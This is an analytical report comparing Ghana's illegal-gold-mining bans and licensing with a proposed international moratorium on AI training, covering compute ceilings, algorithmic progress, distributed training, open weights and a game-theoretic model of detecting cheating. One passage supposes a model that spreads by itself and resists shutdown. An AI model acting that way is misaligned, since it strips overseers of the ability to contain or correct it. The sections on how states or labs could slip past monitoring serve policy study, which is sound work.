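Campaign spending in the United States, like election financing in Ghana, makes politicians depend on an industry they are supposed to control. But the American spending is mostly legal and at least partly public. Voters can find out that a candidate has an AI company's support, whereas a journalist had to go undercover and film Bissue to expose him.

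### Military and classified programmes

Some government use of AI is already secret. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models built for US national security agencies that handle classified information. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a classified facility was only using such models or also training stronger ones.

Barnett expects states that bar inspectors from military data centres to bar them from classified research too. He finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders would probably accept similar inspections for AI only if they feared a race more than exposing their secrets.

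### Which safeguards work against which problem

Outside inspectors are most useful against bribery. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of bribing any one inspector. If two inspectors check each site, either can report a violation, and their choices are independent, the company's chance of bribing both falls to 4%. Two colleagues who answer to the same minister may not choose independently. An American and a Chinese inspector would be a better pair, because each government would want to catch the other side cheating. No rival government had a comparable interest in catching Operation Vanguard's soldiers taking bribes.

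Inspectors are much less useful if the government itself depends on the industry, because it can legally raise the compute threshold, cut the inspectors' budget or ignore their reports. A rival state can then threaten to resume its own training, which gives the government a reason to keep the rules strict. But if both governments want stronger AI for their armies and economies, they may agree to loosen the limit, and inspectors would then confirm compliance with rules that no longer prevented much.

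Whistleblowers can expose a bribed inspector or a secret laboratory. In *State Capture in the Militarised Fight Against Illegal Small-Scale Gold Mining in Ghana*, Jasper Ayelazuno and Maxwell Aziabah blame a "shadow state" of politicians, chiefs, businesspeople and members of the security forces. According to Graphic Online's *Dismantle shadow state to solve galamsey crisis*, Ayelazuno wants Ghana to protect whistleblowers and journalists as part of the remedy. Someone in a classified AI programme would need more protection, because reporting it to a foreign inspector could be a serious crime at home. Whistleblowers also have nothing to expose when a government openly favours its AI companies.

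Open dependence is easier to reduce before a moratorium starts. Governments could sell their stakes in AI and chip companies, limit campaign spending, and pay inspectors from a fixed budget. Inspectors funded by a levy on AI chip sales would lose funding whenever they blocked a shipment, much as Amansie Central loses a fee whenever it removes a chanfang.

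## How long a limit on AI training holds as technology improves

A limit on AI training can weaken even if nobody breaks it. Through algorithmic progress, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP allows more capable models every year. Barnett points out that a compute threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model below the threshold is harmless.

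### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 3× estimate covers only pre-training and comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. The 60× estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. The median rate was 16× a year, and 60× is an average that depends on subjective weights. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was about 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

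Estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls have wide ranges because companies often don't reveal how much compute they used. Estimates based on a few data points can also be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to match a model's performance would fall 244-million-fold in a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. A comparison over a longer period suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier but did much better on a standard knowledge test.

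Algorithmic progress might slow under a moratorium that limits the size of training runs, because some improvements help only in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain, and much of the rest depended on scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts progress at only about 1.6× a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.

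Better data is probably another large source of progress. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If a moratorium left existing models in use, developers could use distillation to reach today's capabilities while staying under the training limit. But distillation alone wouldn't produce a model much better than the larger one.

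Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much compute it would take to match Grok 4's capability at two rates of progress, and how many H100s could supply that compute in a year at half their peak speed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | H100s | FLOP needed at 10× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
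| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 10,600 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3,500 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 | 5 × 10²³ | 32 |

If a model needs *C* operations now and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a ceiling *T* after

*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln *g* years.

With the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, this takes 5.7 years at 3× a year, 2.7 years at 10× and 1.5 years at 60×. The newest models have probably used more compute than Grok 4. If they used five times as much, it would take about a year and a half longer at 3× and about eight months longer at 10×.

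Chips are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At 2025 prices, the 32,000 H100s in the first row would cost about $1 billion. If both trends continued for three years, enough chips for the same capability would cost about $11 million at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and $300,000 at the faster one. Far more people could then afford to break the moratorium.

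Supporters of the MIRI draft would let people use today's models, so the ceiling fails only when someone can train a dangerous model below it. Nobody knows how much compute training such a model would take. If it would take a hundred times as much as Grok 4 with present methods, the ceiling would last 9.8 years if training became 3× as efficient each year, and 4.7 years if it became 10× as efficient. Governments could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but they would have to restrict more harmless work and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model.

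New technology has made small-scale gold mining more destructive but in one way easier to police. A small crew with an excavator can ruin a river much faster than one with pans, but it depends on an expensive machine that soldiers can see and seize. Algorithmic progress in AI instead reduces the equipment needed for dangerous work, so enforcement becomes harder as the possible harm grows.

### What research restrictions would change

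A ban on research into better methods would slow this decline. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such a ban to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. Progress would fall by less than effort, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress depends on the square root of research effort. Cutting effort to 10% would then cut the speed to 32%, and a rate of 10× a year would become about 2.1×. The training compute needed for today's frontier capability would take 8.5 years to fall below the MIRI ceiling instead of 2.7. If effort fell to 1%, it would take 27 years. Slower progress would give governments much more time, but they might still have to lower the ceiling if the moratorium lasted for decades, as the MIRI draft allows.

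The restrictions would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms. AI companies spend billions on data, and much of that work also improves legal products, so it would be hard to separate permitted research from forbidden research. A ban also couldn't erase methods that researchers had already published.

Stopping the publication of research would still help, because finding out what works costs more than repeating it. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. A competitor who learned the results could skip many of those experiments.

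Restrictions on human researchers would matter less if AI systems could do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could then keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In Tadepalli's model, it can do so only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it can do with a given amount of compute both grow fast enough. If AI's share of tasks grows too slowly, progress has to wait for people to do the rest. If its efficiency grows too slowly, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

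Tadepalli measures both the range of tasks and efficiency by their returns on research, meaning how many times each doubles when total research effort doubles. Acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates. Efficiency usually had the lower return, and researchers have also measured it least well, with estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

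The model covers only the compute needed to run AI researchers. It leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training and experiments would hold them back, and a moratorium would create that shortage. So the result doesn't show that a moratorium has a 49% chance of failing, but it does suggest that a limit on training should come with a limit on using existing models for AI research.

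### Training across separate sites

Compute limits also become harder to enforce if developers can train one model across many sites. Large companies already do this with a few big clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Google researchers are still improving the methods (Douillard, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

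One reason to spread a training run across several sites is that a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Each of the dozen sites would still be large enough to find easily, so spreading the run among them wouldn't do much to hide it.

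Training over the internet, using many small clusters or volunteers' computers, is a greater concern. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such projects had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. The biggest used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the MIRI ceiling. The compute used in these projects had been growing by 20× a year, compared with 5× for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because gathering enough chips would be hard.

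If a moratorium stopped frontier training and projects that train over the internet kept growing at their old pace, they would close a thousandfold gap in about 2.3 years. The MIRI draft would forbid them from growing much further, since its ceiling applies to the whole training run wherever the chips are. An open project that recruits volunteers could hardly keep a violation secret, and a private group would have to obtain all the chips itself.

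This is probably why Kryś, Sharma and Egan write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that such methods could undermine key assumptions of compute governance but that export controls would remain relevant. Governments could also lower the limit on the size of clusters that people may keep without monitoring. Barnett warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

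### Why releasing a model is nearly irreversible

These limits on training do little once someone has published the weights of a dangerous model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a company permanently loses these options when it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private computers. Open weights also let people keep their data private and researchers study the model.

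A court can order a website to remove a model's weights, but it can't recall copies that people have already made. Barnett thinks the authorities might contain a leak if only a limited group had received the weights, though proving that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult. A model that could spread by itself and resist shutdown would be harder to contain. He cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and he doubts that even these measures would be enough.

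Open-weight models are several months behind the best private ones. In tests of hacking skills, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months on hacking in October, and Epoch AI found that the gap in overall capability has averaged four months since January. A moratorium that stopped only the leading companies would therefore give open-weight developers time to catch up. If it stopped everyone at once, the strongest models might stay private, but only as long as nobody leaked or stole them.

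Even if the weights stay private, governments can't reliably delete a model once it has been trained. Barnett notes that an ordinary training run leaves many copies of the model on different chips, and saved versions from earlier in the run. By contrast, some of Ghana's rivers cleared within about a year of the ban, although mercury remained in the riverbeds.

### Which changes governments could undo

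Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Losing track of existing chips | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| New AI paradigms, or models that gain capability from longer inference | Losing track of new chip production | AI companies' political influence |
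| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Advances in distributed training | States refusing international verification |
| Release of such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of an autonomous model | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it | |
| | Geopolitical changes | |

Everything in the first column involves knowledge or software, which people can copy. The last column lists mostly political problems, which a new government or a frightening accident might solve. Barnett's "catastrophically dangerous" category includes models that can't cause a disaster themselves but could help develop a model that can. An AI that automates research could therefore close off his preferred options before it looked dangerous to the public.

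Some of the table's classifications are debatable. Untracked chips eventually wear out or become obsolete, so governments might regain control of hardware if they could track all new chips. Political influence may be harder to reverse than the table suggests, as Ghana's experience with both of its main parties shows.

Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips and monitoring AI capabilities now, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. These steps wouldn't stop AI development, so they would do relatively little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

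### Gan's model of an agreement between two rivals

An agreement could also become harder to keep even while both sides obey it. Gan models a leading country and a follower that pause AI development but could secretly restart it, and asks whether each would have enough time to respond if the other cheated.

Gan first assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, because companies still install chips to serve customers. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.

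The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed *a*, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month, so the follower's total speed is

*a* + *δG*.

If the leader stops, the follower can copy quickly at first but has less to copy as the gap closes. With *a* constant, the time it needs to catch up is

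*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's initial speed, the formula gives a catch-up time of about twice the original lead. In Gan's full model, where research can also accelerate, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the rates of research and diffusion to fit them, so the 12 months is an assumption of the model.

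The response window is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. If both countries obey the agreement, the gap in capability stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating later therefore needs less time to catch up. It needs 8.61 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. An inspection system that would take ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

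Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within this window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of timely detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*,

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. This is the same reasoning as in Becker's model of crime, except that the penalty is a renewed race instead of a fine.

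If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one during a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *m* = 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so it will refuse any agreement whose monitoring costs it more than 1.5.

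| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Monitoring cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and the leader will restart before a cheating follower could catch up. This is not a failure of deterrence. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, which they never have, so they can't reach an agreement.

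### What the dates depend on

The date when cooperation stops being possible depends most on compute growth and the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. Gan's assumption that installed compute doubles every six months, or grows 4× a year, may already be too fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, though the leading developers' compute may grow faster than the total.

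If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. This is a reason to keep the necessary staff and equipment ready, although doing so would also make the agreement easier to break.

The result also depends on how far one country trails the other. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries couldn't sustain an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. At half that cost, they could at least begin one. If the two countries are equal in both compute and capability, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 when a secret lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it can't start when a six-month lead is enough.

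Gan invented the payoffs, and the model counts overtaking the paused leader as a victory in itself. Counting it this way may be reasonable if a temporary lead gives the follower a military advantage. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would still reach AI better than the best human experts before the follower did. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

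If AI is dangerous enough, a country's threat to resume racing when the other cheats may not be credible. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the danger, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk, so the leading country would rather tolerate cheating than resume racing. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous and the threat becomes credible, but cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

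Even in the main example, monitoring that deters a rational government would often fail to catch a reckless one. With a 32% chance of timely detection, 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for. This is a serious problem if, as Scher and colleagues believe, even one breakout would be too many. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

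Countries could make the agreement last longer by including joint safety research. If the follower had to do as much of this research as the leader, and inspectors could verify this, cooperation would become safer and more valuable. In Gan's example, the agreement would then last until month 25.5, still less than half as long as the five-year pause in Plan A.

Limiting the number of new chips could help more. Inspectors would keep roughly the same amount of time to catch a cheater, because that time shrinks only while compute keeps growing. The MIRI draft already calls for tracking chips from the factory, so governments would know how many each side was adding. Chipmakers would lose sales, and users of existing models would have to share the available capacity.

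## Licensing small-scale miners instead of banning them

A government that can't stop a million people from mining may do better to license some of them and hold them to rules. Ghana has licensed small-scale miners since the 1980s, and its 2017 moratorium ended with a new round of licensing. Licensing is also the main alternative to a moratorium on AI, so it matters whether miners obeyed licences any better than bans.

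### What a licence is meant to change

Formalisation draws heavily on the work of the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, who argued that poor people work outside the law because the law doesn't recognise what they own. Arthur-Holmes and Ofosu (2024), in *Rethinking state-led formalisation of artisanal and small-scale mining (ASM)*, explain how the idea applies to gold. A miner with legal title to a plot can borrow from a bank instead of from gold merchants, who tend to keep him in debt. In return, he has to follow environmental and labour rules. The authorities learn who he is and where he works, so they can tax, train or punish him.

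A licence also gives the miner something to lose. Suppose the earlier miner, who owns only $500, could save $2,000 a season by leaving his pits open and letting muddy water run into the river. If he would also lose a licence worth $6,000 to him when caught, the detection rate needed to deter him falls from 80% to 24%. A two-year prison sentence has the same effect, but the state has to pay for his food and guards.

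But the licence is worth only the difference between what a miner earns with it and what he could earn without it. If he can dig illegally in the next valley and sell the gold at the same price, losing the licence costs him almost nothing, and the required detection rate goes back to 80%. Licensing therefore depends on action against unlicensed miners and can't replace it. Ghana weakens its licence because its state buyer, GoldBod, also buys gold from illegal mines.

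### Ghana's licence, step by step

For most of the twentieth century, few Ghanaians could mine gold legally. According to a lawyer's commentary in MyJoyOnline, a colonial ordinance required prospectors to be able to read or understand the law and to prove that they had enough money. Some such rules survived independence. A 1986 law gave small-scale mining brief and reluctant recognition, a fuller legal framework followed in 1989, and the Minerals and Mining Act of 2006 devotes a chapter to small-scale mining. The lawyer considers the 2006 Act, as written, one of the best in the world and blames successive governments for not applying it.

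A miner in Ghana first needs land. The state owns all minerals, but chiefs, clans and families own about 78% of the land above them (Adu-Baffour, Daum and Birner, *Governance challenges of small-scale gold mining in Ghana*, 2021). The miner applies to the government for the right to the gold and negotiates compensation separately with the landowner. Once he has the mineral right, the landowner can't legally keep him out (Ainuson, *Ensuring Security in Areas with Rich Mineral Resources*). He then needs at least three documents.

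| Document | Who issues it | Main requirements | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale mining licence | The minister, advised by the Minerals Commission | Ghanaian citizen aged 18 or over, plot of up to 25 acres | Up to 5 years |
| Environmental permit | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Assessment of the damage, proof of compensation, plan for restoring the land | 2 years |
| Operating permit | Chief Inspector of Mines | The other two documents and an approved plan of work | 1 year |

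A mine that affects a river or a forest also needs a permit from the commission in charge of it, and the district assembly has to approve the development. In April 2025 the Minerals Commission announced that a licence alone no longer gave miners the right to start work, according to Graphic Online's *Three-step clearance now required before mining* (2025). But Adu-Baffour and colleagues had described the operating permit as compulsory four years earlier, so the Commission may have been announcing that it would start enforcing an existing rule.

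The rules are lighter for small mines than for large ones. Ghana's EPA usually reviews a small miner's application at a desk, without a full study or a public hearing. Large companies have to deposit a bond that the state can spend on restoring the land if they don't. Small-scale miners have to fill their pits within a month of finishing, but they pay no bond, so they lose no deposit if they leave the pits open. *Policies and legal challenges in small-scale gold mining in Ghana*, a doctoral thesis (Kokofu, 2021), recommends requiring bonds before any mining starts. This would give miners a reason to restore the land, but it would also make the licence even harder for poor crews to afford.

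The Minerals Commission's *Licence Acquisition Procedure* sets time limits for most steps. They add up to 106 days if the applicant pays the fees at once, which fits the Commission's estimate of three to four months. But it sets no limit for the minister's decision, which may be where many applications get stuck. Arthur-Holmes and Ofosu quote an interviewee from an earlier study who complained that an application at the ministry "can sit there for months". The miners' association said that the environmental permit alone took a year, according to MyJoyOnline.

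### Why an estimated 85% of mining stayed illegal

Kumah's *Ghana’s illegal mining continues because the rules and reality are disconnected* cites an estimate that more than 85% of small-scale mining operations in Ghana are illegal. The figure is rough because nobody has a reliable count of illegal miners. Even if the true share were only half, that would be a poor result after more than thirty years of licensing.

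Kumah interviewed miners, landowners and officials in three communities in 2020 and 2021. He found that most informal mines were productive for only 6 to 18 months, while getting a licence could take up to three years. One illegal miner told him that "it doesn't make sense to wait for three years for a licence" to do a six-month project. Even at the official pace, a miner with a six-month deposit would wait more than three months for a licence, and someone else might mine the gold first.

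Faster licensing wouldn't help where there is no land to license. Around the town of Prestea, in the west, multinational companies hold most of the concessions, and a traditional leader asked Arthur-Holmes and Ofosu how anyone there could mine legally. Hilson and Hilson (2015), in *Entrepreneurship, poverty and sustainability*, trace this problem partly to the World Bank, which in 1992 advised African governments to make small miners compete for mineral rights on the same terms as large companies. Hilson and Hilson argue that governments designed their rules for ambitious businesspeople, when most miners were people who had no other work.

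Chiefs offer a quicker alternative. In *The License is Just a Piece of Paper* (Kumah, 2022), a miner in Talensi, in the north-east, said he saw no point in applying for a licence because the chiefs and earth priests gave land to young people who needed work. Chiefs have no legal power to grant mineral rights, but Kumah found that it seemed impossible to mine anywhere without the local chief's consent, even with a licence. Licensed miners therefore have to satisfy the state as well as the chief, when they could mine illegally with the consent of only the chief and perhaps the police.

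Much of this evidence comes from miners, who would rather blame paperwork than admit that they want to avoid taxes and inspections. But some officials agree. A Minerals Commission official told Kumah that the shortage of worthwhile land set aside for local miners was a key cause of illegal mining. Kokofu, who surveyed and interviewed 485 people, also found that the licensing system was tedious, that it had too few staff to monitor miners, and that some officers were corrupt or compromised.

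The Commission's head replied that miners can now apply online at any hour, according to MyJoyOnline's *Small-scale mining licensing system has been improved*. This should save applicants some travel, but it does not ease the shortage of land.

Several researchers want Ghana to stop giving the same licence to miners with pans and crews with excavators. Arthur-Holmes and Ofosu propose five types of licence, including one for underground mining, one for riverbeds and one for partnerships with large companies. Kumah cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, where artisanal miners need only "exploitation cards", and Cameroon, which has separate rules for artisanal mines and for small mines with proven deposits.

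Simpler licences would probably allow many panners to work legally. They would do less to protect the rivers, because crews with excavators cause far more damage than panners and can more easily afford the present licence.

### Licensing after the 2017 ban

By the time Ghana lifted its moratorium, it had vetted 1,350 miners and issued about 900 licences, according to Oxford Business Group. The new rules required electronic tags on machines and at least one employee trained in sustainable mining by the University of Mines and Technology. They also banned making, transporting or using equipment for dredging rivers.

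After twenty months of moratorium, most of the industry's more than one million workers had been neither licensed nor arrested. Even if every licence had covered a crew of 50, which is a generous assumption, 900 licences would have legalized only 45,000 people, or less than 5% of the workforce. Adu-Baffour and colleagues cite a count of 1,129 arrests by the soldiers of Operation Vanguard.

The government also planned community mines, where former illegal miners would work together on land it had set aside. This directly addresses the shortage of land, and members can share the cost of permits and equipment. But the first cohort was to have only about 3,000 members, or 0.3% of the workforce. The Institute for Security Studies reports that the programme has expanded slowly since 2019, and that residents in some areas say political interests keep people out.

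### Forest reserves: from prohibition to permits and back

Ghana's forest reserves allow a more direct comparison of banning and licensing. In late 2022 the government introduced a regulation, L.I. 2462, that replaced a ban on mining in protected areas with permits granted at officials' discretion. An environmental campaigner quoted by Reuters said it opened nearly 90% of the reserves to mining. The government repealed it in December 2025.

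Ghana's government, which had defaulted on its debt in 2022 and needed money from gold, sharply increased the number of mining permits it approved under the new rules, according to Mongabay's *Ghana hollows out forests and green protections to advance mining interests* (2024). The permits alarmed environmentalists. Activists blamed industrial operations, both legal and illegal, for most of the damage.

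A master's thesis by Barend (2026), *The Ecological Impacts of Un-Protecting Forests*, tested whether the permits led to more deforestation. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in places the policy affected. For example, if vegetation declined by 3% in exposed reserves and by 2% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be a decline of one percentage point. Barend divided satellite images into small squares and matched exposed squares with similar unexposed ones.

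The thesis found no evidence of large-scale vegetation loss after the rule changed. In protected areas within five kilometres of active gold mining, vegetation health improved by up to 5% over two years before the effect faded.

Permission to mine is unlikely to make a forest healthier by itself. Permit holders may have kept illegal crews off their land, or plants may have been growing back over older pits. The improvement may also come from a difference between the two groups that the matching missed. Satellite measures of vegetation health usually depend on how green the land looks, so young bushes and crops that have replaced old forest can score well. A company may also take years to start digging after it gets a permit, and the regulation lasted only three years.

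One master's thesis isn't enough to establish this result, but it is plausible because illegal miners were already working in the reserves during the prohibition, so legal permission may have changed little. For the same reason, the repeal may not save much forest unless the government also removes the illegal miners. Reuters reported that by then they were active in 13 of Ghana's 16 regions.

### Peru's registry of miners

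Ghana made its licence hard to get, whereas Peru let miners register first and meet the requirements later. Peru launched its registry, REINFO, in 2017 and intended to close it in 2020, according to LatinNews' *Peru again extends mining formalisation deadline* (2025). Miners said they needed more time, and the government repeatedly extended the deadline.

By January 2021, only about 1% of the registered miners in Madre de Dios, where Operation Mercury took place, had completed the licensing process, according to *Ampliación en la inscripción del Reinfo* (2024), a brief from SPDA, a Peruvian environmental law group. In June 2025, the registry had more than 82,000 members nationwide, but only about 20,000 were active and the rest were suspended, according to La Cámara's *Gobierno ampliará el Reinfo hasta fin de año*.

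The repeated extensions help explain why. Let *C* be the cost of meeting the requirements, *L* what a miner would lose if the government closed the registry and shut him down, and *h* the chance that it really will do so at the next deadline. Finishing pays only if

*hL* > *C*.

Suppose finishing the licensing process costs a miner $5,000 and being shut down would cost him $20,000. Finishing makes financial sense only if he thinks the deadline has more than a 25% chance of holding, and after several extensions he has little reason to think so. In June 2025 Peru's mines minister said that an extension to the end of the year would be the only one, but that December Congress voted to extend the deadline by another year.

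Politicians had reasons to keep extending the registry. World Mining Congress' *What's next for REINFO and the mining sector?* reports that miners had protested when the government announced a final extension, and that Congress debated the next one five months before a general election in which many members wanted to keep their seats. The registry had also created a large group of voters who wanted it to stay open, because almost no miners had finished the licensing process and those who hadn't stood to gain from another extension.

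Registration didn't even make miners easy to find, and inspectors have to reach miners to threaten them with suspension. In the Gobierno del Perú's *Exposición de motivos*, a memorandum on new rules for the process, the government admitted to faults in the registry's information and difficulty notifying miners of official decisions.

Critics go further and say that the registry protects illegal mining. Observatorio de Minería Ilegal's *Análisis de los planes de gobierno segunda vuelta* (2026) argues that the extensions have let miners extract and sell minerals without following environmental, labour or health rules. By one estimate, about $6.2 billion (40%) of Peru's $15.5 billion in gold exports in 2024 came from illegal sources. Eight years of registration had therefore not brought the trade under control, though the estimate doesn't show how much of the illegal gold came from registered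 miners.

### Independent checks in Congo

The best evidence that permits can reduce damage comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, which changed who checked its permit holders. In 2003 the government began requiring mining companies to submit environmental studies and plans, and it could suspend those that broke the rules. But only the mining registry, whose main purpose was to promote mining, reviewed these documents. A 2013 decree also required approval from the environment ministry and an environmental licence that the public could inspect.

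*Environmental Protection after Civil War* (Kikuta and Kamahara, 2022) measured the effect of both reforms on forests. Congo's permit zones follow a grid of roughly one-kilometre squares, so their edges often cut through forest that is similar on both sides. The study compared land up to 3.5 kilometres inside and outside these edges, before and after each reform. An outside change, such as a rise in mineral prices, should have affected both sides about equally.

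The 2003 rules had no measurable effect. After 2013, annual forest loss increased by 0.46 percentage points inside the zones and 0.49 points outside. The 0.03-point difference is small, about 6% of the increase, but unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no such change in the permit zones of Gabon, which is also in the Congo Basin, so a regional cause is less likely.

Kikuta and Kamahara estimate that the decree saved 863 km² of forest in five years. This looks too high, because 0.03% of the about 356,000 km² of forest they studied is 107 km² a year, or some 530 km² over five years. The saving would be smaller still if that percentage applied only to land inside the zones.

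The result is also no longer statistically significant if the researchers use a curve instead of a straight line for the trend near the edge of a zone. They attribute this to the curve fitting random variation too closely. Companies might also have moved their logging elsewhere. The researchers found no sign of this just outside the zones but couldn't rule it out farther away. Kikuta and Kamahara (2025) later published the study in the *Journal of Peace Research*.

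The study mainly covers operators with permits, many of them companies, rather than the small crews who dig without one. The independent reviewers probably worked much as Saavedra's letters did in Colombia, by making officials and operators worry that someone else would notice a violation. Most of the benefit seems to have come from operators who kept their permits and behaved better, although the data don't rule out that the worst operators also left.

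### Permits that hide illegal gold

A permit can make illegal mining easier to hide. Brazil's "ghost" mines, described earlier, let sellers claim a legal origin for gold from forbidden areas. Under a ban, anyone found selling newly mined gold must have broken the law, but under licensing an inspector has to work out which mine the gold came from.

Licensed miners can also break the conditions of their licences on their own plots. Arthur-Holmes and Ofosu found that many in Ghana used different methods from those in their applications. Some thought a licence allowed them to mine however they liked, and others had hired engineers to complete the paperwork and didn't know what they had promised. An inspector who checks only whether a miner has a licence would miss these violations.

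### Licences as rights

Licences can also make a later ban harder, because holders acquire legal rights. *Legal Implications of Banning Mining Operations in Ghana* (Ankomah and Donyina, 2025) sets out the limits on the minister's power to cancel a licence. The minister can do so on grounds that include unpaid fees, false statements and a conviction for smuggling, but must first give the holder time to correct a breach. Holders of a large mining lease get at least 120 days, and holders of most other mineral rights get at least 60.

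The minister may also revoke a small-scale licence in the public interest, and widespread pollution might qualify. But Ankomah and Donyina think a court could overturn a mass cancellation that punished miners who had done nothing wrong. Large companies have stronger protection. Some have agreements that shield them from changes in the law for 15 years, and they could claim heavy damages if the government closed their mines.

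Despite these rights, the government ordered licensed miners to stop work in 2017. Miners' political influence may matter more than their lawsuits. Licensed miners had loans to repay and an association to organise protests, and Peru's miners won extensions without completing the licensing process.

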